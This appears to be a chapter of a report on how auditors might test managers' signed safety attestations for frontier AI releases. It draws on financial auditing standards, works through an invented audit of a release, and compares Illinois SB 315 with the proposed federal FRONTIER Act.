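Internal statements about an AI model have one advantage over financial ones. If the developer keeps the exact model version, settings and test, someone else can rerun the test and compare the results. A financial statement can depend on an event that can't be repeated, such as a phone call in which a salesman promised a hospital that it could return its scanners.

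## How should an auditor treat layered internal attestations?

An auditor who can rerun a developer's tests still has to decide which to rerun and when a manager's signature is enough. Financial auditors, who have faced this choice for decades, accept signed statements from management as evidence but not as a substitute for testing.

### What financial auditing has settled

At the end of an audit, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer sign a letter to the auditor confirming, for example, that they have handed over all the financial records and disclosed any fraud they know of. Auditors call these statements written representations. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee the auditors of public companies, covers them in its standard AS 2805. Under this standard, representations are part of the evidence but cannot replace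 the procedures an auditor needs to support an opinion. If other evidence contradicts a representation, the auditor has to investigate and reconsider how far to trust the rest. If management refuses to sign, the auditor can't give a clean opinion.

The auditor therefore learns more from a refusal to sign than from a signature. The letter is most useful on matters that nobody outside management can check, such as whether a company intends to close a factory or whether an AI developer plans to loosen a filter after launch. It is less useful on the share of attacks that the filter stops, because an auditor can measure that.

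In October 2013, the PCAOB's staff discussed managers' internal sign-offs in an alert on points that inspectors often criticized in audits. Checking that someone signed off on a review gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review worked, according to *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*, a summary by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms.

Under the alert, auditors also can't rely only on asking managers whether they did the review. Nor can they conclude that a review works because they found no errors in the accounts, since there may have been none to catch. An auditor of AI releases would need a similar rule, because the absence of known harm from a release doesn't show that anyone reviewed it well.

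The standard behind the alert, which the PCAOB has since renumbered AS 2201, ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the check (reperformance). The standard does not rank signed attestations, but an attestation most resembles an answer to a question. Similarly, the SEC's 2007 guidance to management on evaluating internal controls accepted self-assessment as evidence, but warned that people who operate a control are less objective about it, so their own assessments generally provide less evidence.

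### How auditors test a review

An auditor tests whether a manager's review works by asking what the manager was trying to catch, how closely she looked, what information she used, whether she was competent to judge it, and what she did when something seemed wrong. The table applies these questions to the hypothetical scanner company and to the constructed AI release, in which five managers sign statements for a safety lead. The PCAOB's staff wrote about financial accounts, so applying the questions to AI is an inference.

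| What the auditor examines | The division head's review of sales | The safety lead's review of a release |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Should it catch sales recorded too early, or only odd totals? | Should it catch weak tests, or only missing forms? |
| Precision | Does he look at single contracts, and how big a difference makes him investigate? | Does she see each test result, and which result would make her stop the release? |
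| Inputs | Does the sales report include every contract? | Do the test logs include every run? |
| Competence and authority | Can he judge a right of return and correct the figure? | Does she understand the biology tests, and can she delay the launch? |
| Follow-up | What did he do about the last odd figure? | What happened after the last failed test? |

An auditor who asks only whether a review was done can easily overlook how precise it was. Suppose the division head compares each quarter's sales with the budget and investigates any difference above 10 percent. The doubtful $6 million contract is 6 percent of his division's revenue, so he could do this review faithfully every quarter, and truthfully tell the auditor so, without ever looking at the contract.

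CAQ notes that when a reviewer works from a computer-generated report, the auditor should test the controls over that report as well as the review. However carefully a safety lead studies a summary of test results, they can't notice runs that the summary leaves out.

The best evidence that a reviewer did her job is usually the record of her follow-up. The auditor picks a case where something differed from what was expected and asks for the reviewer's question, the answer, and her reason for accepting it. If a reviewer has raised no questions in two years, either nothing was wrong or she was not checking, and the auditor has to test the underlying work to find out which.

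#### Claims that are matters of judgment

Many claims behind an AI release are judgments, like the estimates in a company's accounts. Financial auditors can test how the company made an estimate, make their own, or check the estimate against later events. They must also compare the previous year's significant estimates with the outcomes to see whether management's errors tend to be in one direction.

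An AI auditor could do the same. She could examine the test method, commission a separate test, and look at what users and outside researchers found after the release. She could also list a developer's past risk assessments and mark the ones it later changed. For example, OpenAI raised its assessment of Astra's cybersecurity ability after more testing. One upward revision doesn't show bias, and the company deserves credit for reporting it. But if a developer had revised ten assessments and raised nine of them, the auditor should expect its next assessment to be too low as well.

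### What a clean signature is worth

Suppose that 10 percent of the claims in a chain are defective, and that managers sign 98 percent of sound claims without an exception. How much a clean form should change an auditor's mind then depends on how often managers also sign defective claims without an exception. The table follows 1,000 claims through two invented chains. A refusal to sign counts as an exception.

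| | Careless chain | Careful chain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defective claims signed clean | 90% | 30% |
| Clean forms | 972 | 912 |
| Defective claims among the clean forms | 90 (9.3%) | 30 (3.3%) |
| Exceptions | 28 | 88 |
| Defective claims among the exceptions | 10 (36%) | 70 (80%) |

A clean signature lowers the chance of a defect from 10 percent to only 9.3 percent in the careless chain, but to 3.3 percent in the careful one. An auditor who reads only the clean forms can't tell the chains apart, because the forms are identical. But the careful chain has three times as many exceptions, and most of them are about real defects.

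Extra signatures help the careless chain very little. If three managers like these independently judge and sign the same claim, the chance of a defect falls only to 7.9 percent. Three careful, independent signers would lower it to about 0.3 percent. If the careful signers all rely on the same evidence, the second and third signatures may add nothing, leaving the chance at 3.3 percent.

The number of exceptions can also mislead. A third company might have managers as careful as those in the second chain but much better work, with only 10 defective claims in 1,000. Its managers would report about 27 exceptions, almost the same number as in the careless chain. An auditor who treated a short list of exceptions as proof of carelessness would wrongly conclude that the managers of the best of the three companies were careless.

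To separate these cases, the auditor has to test some clean claims herself. If she picks 30 at random and can recognize any defect, she has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one defect in the careless chain and about a 9 percent chance at the company with few defects. She should also read the exceptions, because a manager who records an amount, a date and the reason for her doubt has evidently looked at something.

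These percentages are invented, and no developer has published the real ones. An auditor could estimate them for a particular chain by counting how many clean claims fail when she tests them, and the estimate would improve with each audit.

### Auditing one release

The constructed release, whose five statements were signed on a Monday for a launch that Thursday, can serve as an example of a full audit. The auditor's findings below are all invented.

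#### Mapping the chain

The auditor begins by listing each statement with its signer, its date, the versions of the model and safety framework it refers to, the evidence behind it, and the person who relied on it. She marks each sentence as a claim about fact, belief, knowledge or procedure to decide how to check it.

She also asks for a list of everyone the company asked to sign, since some of them may not have signed. In this case, one person did not. The form on capability tests went first to the leader of the biology tests, who never returned it, and the head of evaluations then signed for the whole area. The file contains five clean forms and no record of the unreturned one, so an auditor who checked only that every area had a signature would have concluded that the chain was complete.

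#### Following a claim down

Next the auditor takes an important claim and traces it to the raw results. The head of safeguards certified that the filters stopped 970 of 1,000 attempts to get forbidden help. The logs contain 1,180 attempts. His team left out 180 attempts in languages other than English because it planned to test those separately later. The filters stopped 108 of those. With every attempt counted, the share stopped falls from 97 percent to 91.

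His statement was true of the 1,000 attempts he counted. The reader couldn't know he had left others out, and the model that went on sale answers questions in dozens of languages.

#### Following a bad result up

The auditor then picks an unfavourable result from the raw records and follows it upward to see who heard of it. Checks that start from a signed claim begin with what people chose to report. At TSB, such a check would have led from the attestations to a load test that had taken place, but might have missed that nobody had tested the second data centre.

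The auditor chooses the 72 successful attempts, which a tester had marked in a spreadsheet and emailed the head of safeguards about. The head of safeguards told the safety lead that "English-language testing is complete". The safety lead wrote in her statement that the team had tested the safeguards, and the chief executive heard nothing about other languages. No one lied, but by Monday the statements omitted a weakness that a tester had measured on Friday.

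An auditor should take her bad results from sources the signers do not control, such as raw logs, bug lists, outside testers' reports and any anonymous reporting line's records. If she takes them from the exceptions on the forms, she will see only warnings that had already entered the chain.

#### Repeating checks and comparing dates

The auditor reruns a random 200 of the 1,000 English attempts. Model output can vary between runs, so she decides beforehand how large a difference would matter. Monday's version of the filter stops 194 of the 200, or 97 percent, which matches the signed claim. The version that customers received stops 176, or 88 percent.

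According to the company's records of software changes, the difference arose because engineers loosened the filter on Wednesday, two days after the head of safeguards had signed. Nobody asked him to sign again. Financial auditors face a similar gap when they test a control during the year but give their opinion as of a later date. They do further work to cover the time in between, and CAQ lists the length of that period and the risk involved as reasons to do more. For an AI release, even a two-day gap can matter if someone changes the product during it.

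Rerunning the test can't show what it misses, so the auditor also asks an outside specialist to write 50 new attempts of a kind the team has not tried.

#### Looking for shared evidence

The auditor then draws a grid with the five conclusions down one side and the evidence for them along the top. The grid shows that the conclusions on capabilities, safeguards and security all depend on the capability tests, so an error in the biology tests would undermine all three.

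The auditor can use the grid to decide where to spend her time. It would take her a morning to check the security chief's list of 40 employees with access to the model, but she would learn more about the release from a week on the biology tests.

#### Talking to people who signed and people who did not

The auditor interviews each signer alone. She asks what they personally looked at, what would have led them to refuse, and whether anyone suggested different wording. Signers who can't name a result that would have stopped them from signing have probably not reviewed anything, though they may have had good reasons to trust their teams.

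The leader of the biology tests says she had four days for work she thought needed ten. She left the form blank because she thought reporting an exception would start an argument about the launch date. Answers to an auditor's questions are the weakest kind of evidence, so the auditor needs to check a critic's account as carefully as a signer's. The test schedule confirms that she had four days, but it can't show whether the work needed ten. For that, the auditor needs a second specialist's opinion.

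The auditor should also speak to a few people who were not asked to sign. Lowe's experiment suggests that subordinates may stay quiet once a superior has signed, so they may not share what they know unless someone asks.

#### The draft finding

The auditor can now write down what she found, including what she could not establish:

> The company's framework requires it to test safeguards on the version it releases and to report weaknesses to the person who approves the release, and it did neither in full for this release. The records support the signed statement that the filters stopped 970 of 1,000 attempts, but only for attempts in English and for the filter in use on Monday. The statement omits 180 attempts in other languages, 72 of which succeeded. Engineers changed the filter on Wednesday, and when the auditor repeated 200 English attempts, Monday's filter stopped 194 and the released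 filter stopped 176. The leader of the biology tests, who had four days for tests she believed needed ten, did not sign the form. The safety lead and the chief executive did not know this when they approved the release, and three of the five conclusions they relied on depend on those tests. The signed statements therefore did not give the chief executive an adequate basis for approving the release, though the auditor has not found that the model is unsafe or that any signer was dishonest. The company should repeat the biology tests, test the current filter in every language the model supports, and require a new statement whenever someone changes a safeguard after its owner has signed.

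The auditor reports on whether the company did what it promised and whether its evidence supports its claims, not on whether the model is dangerous. A company that keeps every promise in a weak framework would pass an audit that checked only compliance.

### Why keep the attestations?

The example suggests that managers' signatures are useful even if the auditor has to test everything important anyway. The auditor knew at once who was responsible for the figure of 970, and could ask him how he had counted. Without a signed statement, the safeguards team and the safety lead's office might each have said that the number came from the other. The unsigned form was also useful, because it led the auditor to the person with the most important doubt.

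A signature also makes a false statement traceable. If the head of safeguards had invented the 970, the company would have a dated claim in his name to compare with the logs. The SEC used Tolstedt's sub-certifications at Wells Fargo similarly. Attestations also take little time to write. Five managers can each write a page in an afternoon, provided they have already done the work it describes.

Testing is much more demanding. Reruns use computing time, and few specialists can judge whether a biology test was sound. The employees who answer the auditor's questions are often the ones needed to test the next model. An audit can delay the release, but one done afterwards comes too late to prevent early harm. Giving more people access to an unreleased model or a list of successful attacks also raises the risk of a leak.

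Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, weigh costs like these. They expect outside reviews to increase compliance and assure people inside and outside the company, but warn of information security risks, added expense and damage to the company's reputation. They think practices from other industries can partly reduce these problems.

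The auditor's workload also depends on how tight a limit she wants to put on the defect rate. If she tests 59 randomly chosen records and finds no defects, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all the records are defective. To lower that limit to 1 percent, she needs 299 records without a defect. Testing that many is manageable if a computer can repeat each test attempt, but not if an expert has to spend an hour reading each answer.

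Financial auditors save effort by using other people's work, such as that of a company's internal auditors. How much they use depends partly on how competent and objective those people are. The greater the risk that a control has failed, the more of the testing auditors must do themselves, and they must always test some of the work they use. By this standard, an auditor of an AI release could rely on an internal team's check of the access list, but should be slower to rely on the evaluation team's check of its own biology tests.

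Developers can rightly object that auditors have to rely on the developer's staff for many technical judgments, because the staff understand the models better. But the auditor in the example needed no special knowledge of biology to notice a missing form, 180 uncounted attempts or a change on Wednesday.

If an auditor lists every exception as a failing, managers will learn to record fewer the following year. An exception that led to a proper inquiry is evidence that the chain works, and the auditor's report should describe it that way.

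#### How much assurance an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines frontier AI audits as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their practices against relevant standards, with secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from audits of a system over a limited time to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

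Without a scale like this, readers of an audit can't tell a month of testing from a week of reading. At a level where an auditor must allow for deception, she can't give much weight to a signed attestation, because a dishonest company would sign one too. At a lower level she might reasonably accept more attestations, as long as she says so in her report.

Both works are proposals, and neither measures whether audited developers have fewer accidents. Developers and auditors will have little experience to draw on when the first mandatory audits begin.

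### What Illinois requires from 2028

Illinois will require those audits under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an independent yearly audit of large AI developers. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

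From January 1, 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must hire an outside auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The report must explain any material departures and recommend improvements. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information she reviewed, so a reader should be able to tell whether she tested the claims or only collected signed attestations.

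#### "Designation and empowerment"

The Act does not require managers to sign sub-certifications. Its closest provision calls for the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act does not define "internal controls", and takes the clause to mean implementation of the framework.

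An auditor can easily check whether the developer has designated someone, but it is harder to check whether that person is empowered. The auditor could ask whether the safety lead has ever delayed a release, who decides her pay, whether it depends on launch dates, and what happened the last time she asked for more testing. In the invented release, the safety lead had full authority to stop the launch but did not know about the unsigned form or the 72 successful attempts. An auditor who looked only at her job description would have called her empowered, but a useful assessment would report that she lacked the information to use her authority.

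#### Materials, people and good faith

The auditor has a right to see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require her to read them on its premises. The Act does not mention interviews. An auditor could argue that it implies them, because it requires audits consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, but a developer would have some grounds to refuse her interviews with the biology team, for example. She would be wise to settle interview access in her contract.

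Staff may hesitate to talk to the auditor in any case. The Act protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they disclose a serious danger or a violation to state officials, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. That list does not include outside auditors, so an employee who tells one why she refused to sign would have to rely on other whistleblower laws, which may cover the conversation.

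The Act creates another source of evidence by requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety reports. Developers must share these reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. An auditor could compare the reports with attestations from the same months, starting with any department that attested to no problems but had sent in anonymous warnings.

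The ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer accused of making a false statement could therefore also offer clean attestations as proof that it was reasonable to say it had complied. The attestations should carry little weight under the reasoning of the Wells Fargo and TSB cases if senior leaders had reasons to doubt them, but no court has yet interpreted the Act. The developer, not any manager who signed, faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

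### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes a similar yearly compliance audit. The clause closely follows the Illinois text, including the wording on the designation and empowerment of senior personnel. Independent verification organizations licensed by the Department of Commerce would also continually assess the largest developers. All three schemes apply only to developers that have trained very large models.

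| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Frequency | Every year from 2028 | Every year, starting a year after enactment | A report at least every six months |
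| Access | Materials | Materials, records, personnel and systems | Materials, records, personnel and systems |
| Question | Did the developer comply with the Act's section on frameworks? | Did it comply with its own framework? | Are its framework, governance and protections adequate? |

The bill's right of access to personnel and systems would make the audit of the invented release much easier. The auditor could insist on meeting the biology lead and rerun the attempts on the company's own computers. The licensed verifier would also assess whether the safeguards are good enough, which a compliance audit does not assess. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to report it. That would address the problem of outdated signatures, at least once the verifier knew of the change.

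Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. A month later, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to work on the text in September. OpenAI supports the bill's independent reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

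The sponsors have since been revising the text, partly because of a dispute over state laws. Under an outline that Rep. Trahan's office (2026) issued in July, the bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in the areas it covers. A new outline, dated November 19, would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the bill does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of November 29, the sponsors had not released the full revised text.

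The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form their work on AI would take. If a version became law, developers might not need two audits, because Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law that its officials had designated as equivalent, provided the federal audits were at least as strict.

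### The auditor's signature is another layer

Under both the Illinois law and the federal bill, the lead auditor must sign to certify the results of the yearly audit. Readers who can't inspect the work will rely on that signature much as the chief executive relied on the safety lead's. The same problems that weaken a sign-off inside a company can weaken the auditor's. The auditor may have had too little time or accepted the developer's summary of its logs. The developer's managers may also have checked less carefully because they knew an auditor was coming.

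Financial audits show that even professional reviewers with a written list of things to examine can approve faulty work. Before an audit firm issues its opinion, a second reviewer, independent of the team, must evaluate the main judgments. According to CAQ, the PCAOB reported in December 2013 that most firms had suitable procedures on paper, but that in a number of audits where inspectors found deficiencies, the second reviewer should have caught them.

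The federal bill is more precise than Illinois about what the top signatory certifies, but only for licensed verifiers. The lead partner would certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the organization was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed the rules. A verifier could subcontract parts of the work but would remain fully responsible for it. The partner might then want signed assurances from each subcontractor, which would create another sub-certification chain within the verifier's own work.

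Under the bill, a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless a victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This immunity protects honest verifiers from ruinous claims, and few firms might take the work without it, but it also removes a reason to be careful. However, the government would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to record exceptions, a reason that few corporate sub-certification chains give managers.

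At this level, as at the others, the remedy for an unreliable sign-off is for someone to repeat part of the work. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Illinois has no such provision. Its officials can request a redacted copy of the audit report, but a poor audit might go unnoticed until a different auditor looks at the same developer.
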